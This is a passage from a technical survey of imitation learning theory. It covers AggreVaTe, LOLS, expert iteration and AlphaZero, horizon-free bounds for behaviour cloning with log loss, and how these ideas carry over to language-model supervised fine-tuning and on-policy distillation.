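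With finite data and the regression method, the bound becomes looser. If r is the regressor's average excess squared error, the gap is at most about 2T√(|A|r), where |A| is the number of actions. For T = 100, four actions and r = 0.01, this bound is 40. The square root comes from using regression, and other ways of training a cost-sensitive classifier avoid it.

AggreVaTe's larger drawback is how much of the expert's time it takes. A 100-step episode gives DAgger 100 labelled states, but gives AggreVaTe only one number for one action. Ross and Bagnell suggest learning a reasonable policy with DAgger first, then refining it with AggreVaTe. The expert's time matters less if a program can compute the expert's future reward quickly, as it often can in structured prediction. SEARN users were already substituting the expert's future reward for the learner's to save time, and the AggreVaTe analysis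 was the first to justify this shortcut.

AggreVaTe also has the weakness that the mountain ledge example showed in Langford and Zadrozny's 2005 reduction. The recorded rewards can be higher on a route that only the expert can take safely. No policy in the class can then match the expert on that route, so ε_cost is large and the guarantee is weak.

### Putting the learner's future in place of the expert's

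The same paper obtains a reinforcement learning algorithm by exchanging the two halves of each run. No-regret policy iteration (NRPI) draws a state from a supplied exploration distribution ν_t, tries an action there, and lets the current learner finish the episode. It then updates the policy on the resulting costs with a no-regret learner, as AggreVaTe does. For any policy π′ in the class,

J(π′) − J(π̂) ≤ Tγ_N + T Q_max D,

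where Q_max is again the largest possible future reward and D is the average distance between ν_t and the states that π′ visits at step t.

This bound doesn't depend on an expert, but someone must still supply the states. Since Q_max can be as large as T, the second term can grow like T²D, as in the guarantee for PSDP. NRPI learns one policy for all steps, while PSDP learns T policies, but NRPI requires a no-regret learner instead of an ordinary classifier. Ross and Bagnell show that if the exploration distributions converged during training to those of the best policy in the class, the algorithm would always find that policy. They add that no known method can guarantee this convergence.

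The analysis helps explain why approximate policy iteration is often more stable in practice than its worst cases suggest. Training on all past data steadies the policy in the same way as DAgger's growing dataset, even though it means using rewards that earlier, worse policies earned.

### Surpassing the expert

A learner that copies actions can at best match the expert, apart from luck. A learner that sees costs can do better, because the records may show that some action followed by the expert beats the expert's own choice. Let g be the average gain per decision that the best single policy in the class achieves in this way on the states visited in training. The performance difference lemma then gives

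J(π̂) ≥ J(π*) + T(g − γ_N).

If the class contains the expert, g is never negative. AggreVaTe in effect performs one round of policy iteration, starting from the expert.

*Deeply AggreVaTeD* (Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2017) reports such gains with a version that trains neural networks by gradient steps. The learned policies beat imperfect experts by 25% on CartPole, 5.8% on Acrobot (swinging up a two-link pendulum) and 5.4% on a simulated walker, but reached 97% of the expert's reward on a hopping robot. These figures are for the best policy found so far in each run. The theory also requires convexity, which doesn't hold for neural networks.

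The expert's estimates of future reward also reduce the need for exploration. On Acrobot with a limit of 200 steps, a randomly initialized policy almost never earns any reward, and the standard reinforcement learning methods often failed to improve at all. AggreVaTeD could learn before its policy earned any reward because its expert, a value network trained beforehand, estimated the future reward of every action. Sun and colleagues also analyse a binary tree whose rewards lie only at the leaves. Comparing the exact future reward the expert would get from each branch at the root immediately rules out half the tree, whereas a reinforcement learner has to sample the leaves.

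But the improvement stops after that one round, because each action is always judged by what happens when the same expert takes over afterwards. A weak expert therefore remains a poor guide to what the learner could achieve. Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher*, give the example of a website whose existing rules lay out its landing page. A learner guaranteed only to be almost as good as those rules is useless, since the site could just keep them.

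Their algorithm, Locally Optimal Learning to Search (LOLS), always follows the learner to reach states. At each state it tries every action, and after each one, the expert (which they call the reference policy) finishes the episode with probability β, and the learner finishes it otherwise. The rewards become the costs in a cost-sensitive example for a no-regret learner.

The earlier robot example shows why mixing helps. Going right gives a reward of 0.5. Going left leads to a workshop, where slow work gives 1 and fast work gives 0. Suppose the reference policy goes right but would work fast in the workshop, while the learner goes right but would work slowly. If the reference finishes every trial, left appears to be worth 0 and the learner keeps going right. With β = 1/4, left is worth 0.75 on average, so the learner goes left and gets a reward of 1, twice as much as the reference.

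The guarantee covers a policy π̄ that picks one of the learned policies at random for each episode. Let G_t be the most that π̄ could gain by using some other policy in the class at step t only. Then

β(J(π_ref) − J(π̄)) + (1 − β) Σ_t G_t ≤ Tδ.

δ measures how far the learner's choices fall short of the best action for each of the two futures. If δ is small, either π̄ is about as good as the reference and hardly any single change would help, or the first term is strongly negative, meaning π̄ is already much better than the reference. But δ may stay positive even with unlimited data and an unrestricted class, because the learner must choose one action for both futures. For the robot, the best action is left if the learner finishes and right if the reference does.

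Local optimality is also a modest goal. If the learner, like the reference, would work fast in the workshop, always going right is locally optimal. Going left alone earns 0, working slowly alone changes nothing, and earning 1 requires both changes. Even reaching a local optimum can take exponentially long. Chang and colleagues construct problems with two actions per step in which any method that changes one decision at a time needs on the order of 2^T updates, or about 10^15 for T = 50, even with access to the exact value of every policy.

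Their experiments on dependency parsing, which finds the grammatical links between words, varied the quality of the reference, who supplied the states and who finished the episode. The mixture used β = 0.5. When the reference supplied the states, the scores were lower in eight of nine comparisons. The table gives the results with the learner's states, as percentages of words attached to the right parent:

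| Quality of the reference | Reference finishes | Mixture | Learner finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 90.7 | 90.5 | 86.9 |
| Suboptimal | 87.1 | 90.2 | 86.8 |
| Arbitrary choices | 75.8 | 89.4 | 87.5 |

The mixture loses almost nothing when the reference is good and gains 13.6 points when it is bad. Results on the other tasks were less favourable. On a network-intrusion dataset, all three ways of finishing gave practically the same cost when the learner supplied the states. In part-of-speech tagging with an optimal reference, the mixture scored 94.1% and the reference alone scored 95.6%. SEARN scored 94.9% on this task, which contradicts the paper's statement that LOLS did significantly better than SEARN on every task.

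### Expert iteration

Another way to deal with a weak expert is to build a better one. According to *Truncated Horizon Policy Search* (Sun and Bagnell, 2018), a learner with a perfect estimate of future reward only has to look one step ahead, but it has to plan over more steps when the estimate is poorer. A program that can simulate the environment can therefore compensate for a mediocre estimate by searching further ahead.

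Expert iteration, introduced by Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, uses such a search as the expert and a neural network as its apprentice:

1. Let the apprentice play against itself, and collect positions from these games.
2. In each position, run a tree search guided by the apprentice, and record which moves it favours.
3. Train the apprentice to imitate the search.
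4. Put the new apprentice into the search, which makes the search stronger, and repeat.

If the data accumulate over rounds, this procedure without step 4 is DAgger. Step 4 makes it a form of approximate policy iteration. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) points out that each improvement then comes from searching several moves ahead instead of one.

The search in question is Monte Carlo tree search. It plays thousands of simulated games from the current position and keeps statistics on every move it has tried. At each point in the tree it chooses the move with the highest score, which is the sum of

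- the move's average result so far,
- c√(log n / n_a), where n counts visits to the position and n_a counts trials of the move, so that rarely tried moves score higher, and
- a bonus proportional to the probability that the apprentice gives the move, divided by n_a + 1.

Anthony and colleagues tested the method on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges. Their first experiment compared labels with and without costs. They trained one network to predict only the move that the search chose, and another to match the share of simulations that the search spent on each move. When two moves are about equally strong, the search divides its simulations between them, so the second network is penalized only slightly for confusing them. The first network failed to predict the chosen move in 47.0% of positions and the second in 47.7%, yet the second was stronger by 50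 ± 13 Elo points, enough to win about 57% of games between the two.

After three further rounds of DAgger, the network played about as well as the plain search it imitated, winning 87 of 162 games. Adding the network to the search raised the search's win rate against the plain version to 97%, whereas doubling the number of simulations in the plain search gave a win rate of only 56%. Repeating the cycle produced a program that won 75% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion program, when both ran 10,000 simulations per move. A later version of MoHex was considerably stronger but was not available for comparison.

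DeepMind developed the same method independently for Go. Its first AlphaGo learned from 30 million positions played by human experts, but AlphaGo Zero a year later needed none, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts. AlphaZero, presented by Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, extended the method to chess and shogi. Its network takes a position and outputs move probabilities p and a predicted result v. The training loss for each position is

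(z − v)² − Σ_a π(a) log p(a) + a penalty on large weights,

where z is the final result of the game and π(a) is the probability that the search gave to move a. Both main terms are ordinary supervised losses, a regression on results and a classification with soft labels. Most of the work went into producing the labels: 5,000 first-generation TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips, generated the games, and 64 second-generation ones trained the network. AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion.

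### What can be proved about the cycle

Sun, Gordon and colleagues (2018), in *Dual Policy Iteration*, analyse any method that alternates between a fast policy π and a slower, stronger policy η built from it. One round can be split into two parts:

J(π_new) − J(π) = [J(η) − J(π)] + [J(π_new) − J(η)].

The first bracket, Δ, is what the search gains over the current policy. By the performance difference lemma, the second is a sum of the new policy's advantages over η, on the states that the new policy visits. Training can only measure these advantages on the old policy's states. If π_new stays close to π, the two sets of states are similar, and with discounted rewards

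J(π_new) − J(π) ≥ Δ + A/(1 − γ) − (a penalty of order βε/(1 − γ)²).

A is the average advantage over η on the old states, β limits how much the action probabilities may change, and ε is the largest average advantage, positive or negative, in any state. Without search, Δ is zero and the result is the guarantee for conservative policy iteration. If η is an optimal expert in every round, the method becomes AggreVaTeD.

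Sun and colleagues assume a class that contains η, so A is at least zero. A real network usually plays somewhat worse than the search it imitates, which makes A negative. The round then improves the policy only if the search gains more than the imitation loses. For γ = 0.9, an average shortfall of 0.02 per decision adds up to a loss of 0.2, so a search that gains 0.5 leaves 0.3 before the penalty is subtracted.

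The theorem only partly explains the game-playing programs, because neither expert iteration nor AlphaZero enforces a limit like β. As a different safeguard, AlphaGo Zero replaced its best player only with one that beat it in at least 55% of their games. AlphaZero dropped this test, and Anthony and colleagues found they didn't need one. The analysis also assumes a fixed environment, but in self-play the opponent changes whenever the learner does. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that a program trained only against its current self can overfit to that opponent, and recommends keeping older versions to play against.

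*Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019) proves that a similar combination comes close to the optimal values with nearly as few samples as possible. But its supervised learner is a nearest-neighbour method rather than a deep network, so it estimates a state's value from similar states.

### Where the exploration comes from

When neither the search nor the imitation yields more than a small gain ξ, Sun and colleagues bound the remaining gap to an optimal policy by

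C × [ ξ/(β(1 − γ)²) + ξ/(β(1 − γ)) ].

C is again the mismatch coefficient, here for the distribution from which episodes normally start. For γ = 0.9, β = 0.01 and C = 10, a gap of at most 1 requires ξ below about 0.00001. Search can make each round more productive, but this guarantee still depends on a good starting distribution.

The search explores the moves available in each position. In the Hex program, the term for rarely tried moves ensures that the search tries every move at least once, so the apprentice never learns to rule a move out completely. For the same purpose, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero add random noise to the network's move probabilities at the root of the search. But the positions come from games that the programs play, and the search reaches only a limited distance beyond those positions.

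In the row of 50 states with a goal at the far end, trying every sequence of eight moves takes 3^8 = 6,561 simulations and finds the goal only from the last eight states before it. From any earlier state, every move looks equally good, so the apprentice has nothing useful to imitate. Board games are easier because even players moving at random eventually finish a game, and the result gives the network something to learn from.

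## When querying the expert during training helps

The main theoretical reason for querying the expert during training, as DAgger and AggreVaTe do, was that cloning can lose T²ε over a horizon of T steps, where DAgger loses uTε. Foster and colleagues dispute this reason by proving that, when the expert is deterministic and belongs to the policy class, no interactive method can improve on cloning with the right loss for every such class.

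Both older bounds take the classification error ε as given, but a fair comparison starts from the number of demonstrations, n. If the policy class Π is finite and contains the expert, a policy that fits n recordings perfectly has an error of order L/n on new ones, where L = log(|Π|/δ) and δ is the allowed probability of failure. Let R be the largest total reward an episode can pay, so R = T if each step pays up to 1. Leaving out constant factors, the bounds on the value gap are as follows, with an example for L = 20:

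| Method | Bound on the value gap | T = R = 1,000, u = 5, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, older analysis | RTL/n | 2,000 |
| DAgger | uTL/n | 10 |
| Cloning with log loss | RL/n | 2 |

The exact form of the last bound is

J(π*) − J(π) ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ)/n.

Including the constants raises the 2 in the table to about 17, so the figures don't show that cloning beats DAgger. They do show that the two no longer differ in how they depend on the horizon.

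### Why errors need not compound

For each recorded action a in state s, the log loss of a policy π is log(1/π(a|s)). The loss is zero if the policy gave that action probability 1 and very large if it gave the action almost no probability. Language models and most neural classifiers are trained with this loss.

The probability of an episode under π is the product of the environment's probabilities and the policy's. The environment's factors are the same for every policy, so the policy with the lowest total log loss makes the recorded episodes most probable. Cloning with log loss therefore estimates the distribution of whole episodes, and each demonstration is one draw from it.

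Write P_π(τ) for the probability of episode τ under π. The squared Hellinger distance between the learner's and the expert's distributions is

D² = Σ_τ (√P_π(τ) − √P_π*(τ))².

D² is 0 if the two distributions over episodes are identical and 2 if they have no episode in common. Standard theory for maximum likelihood gives D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n with probability at least 1 − δ. The horizon does not appear in this bound.

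To turn D² into a value gap, Foster and colleagues use a distance between policies that looks at a whole episode at once. Let π run an episode, and in every state it visits, ask π′ for an action too. Then ρ(π, π′) is the probability that the two actions differ at least once. The proof has three steps:

1. The value gap is at most R × ρ(π*, π). This is the count of clean episodes from the proof of the quadratic bound, with at most R written off for every other episode.
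2. ρ(π*, π) = ρ(π, π*). The probability that the two policies agree throughout is the sum, over all episodes, of the environment's probabilities times π*(a_t|s_t) × π(a_t|s_t) for every step. Swapping the two policies leaves this sum unchanged.
3. ρ(π, π*) ≤ D². An episode in which the learner departs from a deterministic expert has probability zero under the expert, so it adds its full probability under the learner to D². (Foster and colleagues use the looser ρ ≤ 4D², which is where the factor of 8 comes from.)

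The second step removes the distribution shift. Until their first disagreement, the two policies visit the same states with the same probabilities, so it makes no difference which one chooses the actions. After that, the learner may end up in any state, but the bound already counts the whole reward as lost.

The older bound T²ε is correct for a given ε, but combining it with an ε of order L/n was too pessimistic. A policy can reach that per-step error rate by erring at every step of a few episodes, whereas the quadratic loss arises when it errs at just one step in each of T times as many episodes. No policy can do both, so multiplying the two worst cases introduces an extra factor of the horizon T.

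This argument also works without log loss. Suppose every policy in the class is deterministic and the chosen one matches the expert on all n recordings. A policy that disagrees with the expert in a fraction p of episodes matches all n recordings with probability (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−pn). By a union bound over the |Π| policies, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen policy disagrees with the expert in at most a fraction L/n of episodes, so the value gap is at most RL/n.

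Foster and colleagues argue that log loss is more robust when training doesn't find a perfect fit. If the average number of mistakes per step is off by ε, the learner's total reward can fall short of the expert's by RTε, whereas an excess log loss of ε reduces it by only about Rε. Much of this difference arises because they average the mistakes over the steps but sum the log loss. A better reason to prefer log loss is that it also works for stochastic experts.

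### A limit that queries do not remove

The lower bound is of order T/n when the reward per step is at most 1. It holds for every algorithm, including those that query the expert in each state they visit, and even when u = 1, meaning that no single mistake reduces the total reward by more than one step's reward.

A two-state problem shows how this can happen. Each episode starts in a rare state with probability 1/n and in an ordinary state otherwise, and it stays in that state throughout. In the rare state, one of two actions gives a reward of 1 at each step and the other gives none, and only the expert knows which. After n episodes, the learner has never seen the rare state with probability about 37%. It then has to guess, and if it guesses wrong it loses T in every episode that starts there. The expected gap is about 0.37 × 0.5 × T/n = 0.18T/n. Querying the expert during training doesn't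 help, because no action leads to the rare state.

This theorem rules out a general advantage for interaction, but interaction can still help on particular problems. Foster and colleagues give an example by adding a state where the expert's label reveals which of two policies it follows. A learner that deliberately visits this state can copy the expert perfectly after a few episodes. Recordings of the expert don't contain the state because the expert never visits it. DAgger also misses it, because it only visits states that its current policy reaches.

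### Experiments with longer episodes

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by varying the horizon from 50 to 500 steps in two tasks that don't become harder as they get longer. In Walker2d, a simulated figure has to walk to the right, and in BeamRider, an Atari game, the player shoots enemies. The learner used the same network architecture as the expert, so the class contained the expert, but it started from random weights. They scaled the rewards so that the expert's total stayed near 1 at every horizon.

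For a given number of demonstrations, lengthening the horizon hardly changed the gap in Walker2d and reduced it in BeamRider. Foster and colleagues suggest this is because longer demonstrations contain more labelled states. Their bound is an upper limit, so these results are consistent with it.

The language task was to complete a string of three kinds of brackets so that every open bracket closes in the right order. Both expert and learner were small transformers. Here the gap did grow with length, which Foster and colleagues attributed to longer strings requiring a more complex policy and hence a larger log|Π|. As a rough measure of complexity, they multiplied the norms of the expert network's weight matrices, and this product rose with length. In a driving game, the product rose much less and the gap grew only slightly.

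These results support the claim that a longer horizon alone does little harm. However, they don't include a comparison of cloning with DAgger, and they come from the most favourable case, where the learner has exactly the expert's architecture. The bracket task also shows that horizon-free bounds may be of little practical use, since longer tasks often need more complicated policies.

In one Walker2d training run, log loss on held-out recordings also predicted how well each intermediate policy performed. With squared error as the training loss, policies with about the same held-out loss earned quite different rewards. Both losses produced similar final policies.

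### One policy for all steps, or a policy for each

The bound RL/n is linear in the horizon T only if log|Π| stays fixed as T grows. This is a reasonable assumption when one network makes all the decisions. If the learner trains a separate classifier for each step, as in forward training, log|Π| is a sum of T terms and the bound is again quadratic in T.

Interaction helps in this case. Foster and colleagues analyse a version of DAgger with log loss and obtain a gap of order

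u × Σ_t log(|Π_t|T/δ)/n,

where Π_t is the class of rules for step t. Without shared parameters the sum is about log|Π|, so the bound matches the one for cloning except that u takes the place of R. Suppose T = R = 1,000, u = 5 and each log|Π_t| is 10. Ignoring constants and the smaller logarithms, a gap of 10 takes a million demonstrations by cloning and 5,000 episodes with DAgger.

When all steps share one network, every log|Π_t| can be as large as log|Π|, so the sum can be as large as T log|Π|. The bound then becomes uTL/n, which is no improvement unless u is well below 1. Nearly all applied work shares parameters across steps, so practitioners rarely encounter the case where interaction clearly improves the horizon dependence.

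### Experts who act at random

If the expert chooses actions at random, two sets of demonstrations can differ by luck even when they come from the same policy, and learning slows down. The gap for log-loss cloning is then of order

√(σ²L/n) + R(log n)L/n.

Here σ² is the average squared advantage of the expert's actions, summed over the steps of an episode. It measures how much the expert's random choices affect the reward. If the expert chooses at random between two equally good actions, σ² is zero and the fast rate applies again. At worst σ² is R², and with R = T, learning anything useful takes on the order of T² demonstrations. Reducing the square-root term tenfold requires 100 times as many demonstrations.

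If no action is more than ũ better or worse than the expert's average choice, σ² is at most ũ²T. With T = 100 and ũ = 1, this bound is 100, compared with 10,000 in the worst case. This condition is stricter than recoverability because it also limits how much an action can improve on the expert.

A matching lower bound of order √(σ²/n) also applies to interactive methods, so randomness in the expert alone doesn't give them an advantage. Interaction may still help when the expert's behavior is complicated but mistakes are easy to correct. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step problem in which the expert's first action follows a complicated random rule and a simple second action can repair any first choice. DAgger matches the expert's value after a number of episodes that depends only on δ. An offline learner restricted to the class Π has to learn the complicated rule, which takes on the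 order of log|Π| demonstrations. In a similar problem, even DAgger fails, and only a learner that sees the expert's future rewards, like AggreVaTe, succeeds quickly. Adding those rewards to the recorded demonstrations does not help, because they are missing for the states where the learner needs them. Foster and colleagues call such constructions somewhat contrived.

*Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) studies a learner that can practise in the environment but cannot query the expert or observe the rewards. The algorithm learns the environment's dynamics by practice, so it needs demonstrations only to narrow down the possible reward functions. With total reward scaled to at most 1, it reaches a gap of ε using on the order of σ²/ε² demonstrations times the logarithm of the number of candidate reward functions. The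 bound for cloning has the same form, but uses the number of candidate policies instead. Practice alone can therefore replace many demonstrations if the reward is much simpler to describe than the expert's behaviour, provided the assumed classes contain the true reward and dynamics.

### Experts outside the policy class

All the results in favour of cloning assume that some policy in the class behaves exactly like the expert. If even the best policy in the class differs slightly from the expert at each step, errors can compound again.

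Foster and colleagues do have a version of their bound for a misspecified class, in which the extra loss is R times the smallest possible χ² divergence between the expert's distribution of episodes and a policy's. This divergence can grow with the horizon T, even though T doesn't appear explicitly in the bound. If the expert is deterministic and the best policy in the class gives each expert action a probability of 0.99, the divergence is 0.99^(−T) − 1. For 10 steps it is 0.11, so the extra loss is at most 11% of R. For 100 steps it is 1.73, so the bound guarantees nothing.

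In the lamp example, a 1% misreading rate means that about 63% of 100-step episodes contain at least one misreading, so the count of clean episodes offers little protection.

In a 2025 study of what they call the next-token prediction barrier, Rohatgi and others showed that error amplification reappears in misspecified problems, according to *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026). Cloning-style objectives, which predict one action at a time, face a trade-off between data and computation. More robust versions of cloning have loss guarantees in terms of the horizon and the degree of misspecification.

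GUITAR, the algorithm from *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, instead gives the learner more access to the environment. It starts episodes in states drawn from the expert's distribution, so the learner can see how its own policy performs from there. Its guarantee depends on how well the policy class can match the expert's advantages, which may be possible even when copying every action is not. The guarantee also requires the class to satisfy a structural assumption called a completeness condition.

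DAgger's bound, uTε_N, remains valid when the policy class is misspecified. It can be tighter than the bound for behavior cloning if mistakes are recoverable and some policy in the class does well on the states that learners visit. In the lamp example, mistakes are recoverable, but no policy in the class does well on those states.

### Experts who know more than the learner

Misspecification often arises because the expert has information the learner lacks, so the same observation can carry different labels. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau, 2026) provides evidence from the problem of assigning arriving patients to physicians with limited capacity. The experts were optimization programs of three kinds: some knew all future arrivals, some planned as if the future were certain, and some took the uncertainty into account.

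DAgger brought meaningful gains mainly with the experts that knew the future. With the others, a policy trained once on recordings of the expert already generalized well. This makes sense because an expert who knows that tomorrow will be busy, for example, can keep the right appointments free, so its recordings contain few badly overbooked days. A learner without that knowledge will create some and has to learn how to deal with them.

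However, querying the expert cannot supply the missing information. The best policies in the study came from the experts that planned for uncertainty, so choosing an expert that faces the learner's problem helped more than asking a better-informed expert more questions. The study covers only one application, and the result could differ where a learner's mistakes are harder to undo.

### Corrupted labels and continuous actions

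Querying the expert can help much more when the recordings are imperfect. Sriraman and others (2026), as summarized by Viano and colleagues, assume that the action shown to the learner sometimes comes from a policy other than the expert's. They prove that every offline imitation method then needs exponentially many samples. Their interactive algorithm, NAIL, avoids this requirement by also querying the expert.

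A simple calculation makes the result plausible. Suppose that 10% of actions are corrupted, that the corrupted actions are carried out, and that a single one leads permanently off the expert's path. Then only 0.9^100 of all recordings, or about one in 38,000, follow the path for 100 steps. A learner that can act for itself does not depend on these rare recordings. Once it has learned the early steps, it can return to the later ones as often as needed, query the expert again, and take the most common answer.

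Continuous actions raise another problem, because the distance ρ counts only exact agreement. Steering angles of 2 and 2.001 degrees count as a disagreement, so two deterministic controllers will almost always disagree at some point, making ρ equal to 1 however similar they are. The comparison should instead depend on whether small differences die out or grow.

Suppose the deviation x from the desired path follows x_next = 1.5x + a, where a is the action. The expert always chooses a = −1.5x, which brings the system back to the path in one step. If every recording of the expert starts at x = 0, the data contain only x = 0 and a = 0. A controller that always outputs a = 0.001 fits these data with a squared error of one millionth. When it runs the system, the deviation after t steps is 0.002 × (1.5^t − 1), which is 6.7 after 20 steps and over 380 after 30.

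If the learner can ask the expert about the states it reaches, it can learn the correction −1.5x. With the same constant error of 0.001 added, the deviation then stays at 0.001. The learner could also learn the correction from recordings with varied starting points, so interaction is only one possible remedy. Cloning can still work well with continuous actions, as it did on Walker2d. For further work, Foster and colleagues suggest using assumptions from control theory, which describe stability directly.

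### Copying the expert's values instead of its actions

The methods so far try to reproduce what the expert does. Viano and colleagues consider a learner that only tries to get as much reward as the expert. Experts often have habits that don't affect the reward, such as using a complicated rule to choose between two equally quick streets. A policy class that contains the expert has to include this rule, but Q_π*, the expert's future reward for each action, is the same for both streets. A function class that contains Q_π* can therefore be far smaller than the policy class.

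Their algorithm, OVI, uses the form of the performance difference lemma that follows the learner's states. The loss at each step is the difference in Q_π* between the expert's action and the learner's. Q_π* is unknown, but a policy that does well under every function in the class also does well under the true one. OVI looks for such a policy step by step, as forward training does. For each step t:

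1. Run the policies learned so far to reach step t, and ask the expert for an action in each state.
2. Begin with a policy that picks actions at random.
3. Find the function in the class that most favours the expert's actions over the current policy's.
4. Increase the probability of actions with high values under that function. Go back to 3, and after K rounds use the average of the K policies for step t.

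Unlike AggreVaTe, OVI never sees a reward or an expert's value, only actions. If Q_π* belongs to a finite class of M functions and there are k actions, the number of queries that brings the value gap down to ε is of order

T⁵R⁴ × log k × log(M/δ)/ε⁴,

up to further logarithms. The important part is log M, which takes the place of log|Π|. The powers of T and ε are much worse than for cloning or DAgger. With T = 10, R = 1 and ε = 0.1 the bound is already a billion before the logarithms. A variant called OVI+ reduces the queries to order T³R²/ε², or 100,000 in this case, but still needs the larger number of episodes in the environment.

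Viano and colleagues also prove that offline methods cannot achieve anything similar. A small example shows why. One road leads from the start to depot A and another to depot B. Each depot has two gates, one of which gives a reward of 1 and the other a reward of 0. The expert always drives to A and picks the rewarded gate there. The two candidate value functions differ only in which gate is rewarded at B.

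Both roads are worth 1 to the expert, so a learner that chooses actions only by their value can't distinguish between them. It drives to B half the time and, without data about the gates, picks the wrong gate there half the time. Its expected loss is therefore 1/4, however many recordings it has. Asking the expert once at B is enough to learn which gate is right.

Cloning avoids B by copying the choice of road. But if there are many starting points and the expert's choice at each is arbitrary, the learner has to see each choice separately. In a two-step problem with only two candidate value functions, every offline algorithm needs a number of demonstrations proportional to S/ε, where S is the number of states. With a million states and ε = 0.1, that is about ten million. Offline learning from values becomes possible again if the expert is optimal and its recordings cover the relevant states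 well, though Viano and colleagues doubt that this condition is easy to meet in practice.

Interaction doesn't make up for all the information a learner lacks. A learner given only the reward function may still need on the order of S/ε rounds of interaction, because the reward function identifies good states but not the actions that lead to them.

The experiments used small control tasks, including CartPole and Acrobot. The expert's network had two layers of 64 units, and the learners' networks had 2 to 64 units per layer. Offline methods received ten expert episodes, and interactive methods received ten rounds of labels. Cloning and DAgger both did well with 64 units but got worse as the networks shrank. OVI gave the best results at all sizes and still did well at the smallest. In a separate artificial problem, OVI approached the expert's reward much faster than DAgger, although its episodes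 did not become more similar to the expert's.

This fits the theory, but the control experiments used a simplified version of OVI that learns one policy for all steps, and the proof doesn't cover that version. Network size is also only an indirect test of whether a class contains the expert's policy or its values. It is unknown whether OVI is useful in practice for larger problems.

### The conditions side by side

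| Condition | Does querying the expert help? | By how much |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic expert in the class, one policy for all steps | Not in general | With log loss, cloning is already of order T/n, the limit for every method |
| Separate policy for each step | Yes, if mistakes are recoverable | The factor R in the bound drops to u |
| Random expert in the class | Not in general | Both are limited by σ/√n |
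| Expert's rule is complicated, but its effects are easy to correct | Yes, in constructed two-step problems | From order log of the class size to a number of episodes that depends only on δ |
| Some state reveals which policy the expert follows | Yes, if the learner seeks it out; DAgger doesn't | From order T/n to no gap after a few episodes |
| Expert outside the class | Yes, if mistakes are recoverable and some policy does well on learners' states | From T²ε to uTε_N, where the two errors may differ |
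| Expert has extra information | Yes, in the scheduling study by Gawas and colleagues | Meaningful gains, but less useful than a better-matched expert |
| Corrupted expert actions | Yes | Avoids an exponential number of samples |
| Continuous actions in an unstable system | Yes, in the example above | From exponential growth of the deviation to a constant |
| Learner can represent only the expert's values | Yes | From order S/ε to a number that doesn't depend on S, but grows quickly with T and 1/ε |

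## The same reductions in language-model training

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the horizon T is the length of the answer. The environment only appends the token, so resetting to a state only requires giving the model the partial text and letting it continue.

After training a language model on a huge body of text, developers fine-tune it for particular tasks. Three common fine-tuning methods correspond closely to behaviour cloning, DAgger and policy iteration.

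### Next-token training

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example answers from people or from another model. The loss for an answer y to a prompt x is

−log π(y|x) = −Σ_t log π(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}).

This is exactly behaviour cloning with log loss, so Foster and colleagues' bound applies if some setting of the model's weights reproduces the expert. That condition is often doubtful, because a small model usually can't reproduce a large one. Learning is also slower when a dataset has many human authors, because together they amount to an expert who acts at random.

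Training can make a model worse even when it already matches the expert perfectly. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025, describes a test in which Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, answered general chat prompts and then trained on its own answers. At every practical learning rate, it became worse at following instructions. This may be because each batch of answers differs slightly from the model's average behaviour, so every update changes the model a little, and the data then come from a policy that the model no longer follows. Foster and colleagues' guarantee applies to the policy with the lowest loss on all the data, and gradient steps on small batches may move the model away from that policy.

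It is less clear what recoverability means for text. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) doubt that the usual argument for interaction, that it teaches a learner to recover from its mistakes, applies to a model that can't delete a token. Recoverability depends largely on how the text is graded. If only the final answer counts, the model can correct an earlier mistake in the next sentence, and u may be small, but if a grader judges every sentence, the mistake still counts after the model corrects it.

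### On-policy distillation

Distillation trains a student model to match a teacher. In the simplest version the teacher writes answers and the student clones them. In on-policy distillation the student writes, and the teacher scores each token:

1. Sample answers from the student π.
2. Run the teacher π* once over each answer, to find the probability it would have given to each token.
3. Give each token the score log π*(a|s) − log π(a|s).
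4. Make high-scoring tokens more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, then repeat with new answers.

If the student gives a token probability 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the score is log(0.01/0.5), or about −3.9. The negative of the average score is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the student and teacher agree.

Thinking Machines Lab names DAgger as an inspiration, and both methods train on states the learner visits, with labels from an expert or teacher. Distillation's labels are probabilities instead of single actions. The update rule differs more, because distillation takes a gradient step on fresh answers and then discards them, whereas DAgger adds new data to a growing dataset. Nobody has shown that a neural network trained by distillation meets DAgger's no-regret condition.

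Step 4 also evaluates each token by its own score, ignoring the scores of later tokens. The lab says that including later scores is more mathematically correct, but it found no benefit from doing so. Ignoring them is closer to DAgger, whose loss in each round treats the visited states as fixed.

A guarantee follows from the fact that log-probabilities add up. The per-token divergences on the student's answers sum to D, the divergence between the two models' distributions over whole answers. If the total reward lies between 0 and R, a standard result called Pinsker's inequality gives

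J(π*) − J(π) ≤ R√(D/2).

If a 1,000-token answer has a divergence of 0.00002 per token, then D = 0.02 and the student loses at most 10% of R. The same inequality holds for the forward divergence, which cloning minimises on the teacher's answers. So if a student can match its teacher, training it on its own answers does not improve how the bound depends on the horizon. This agrees with Foster and colleagues' result for DAgger.

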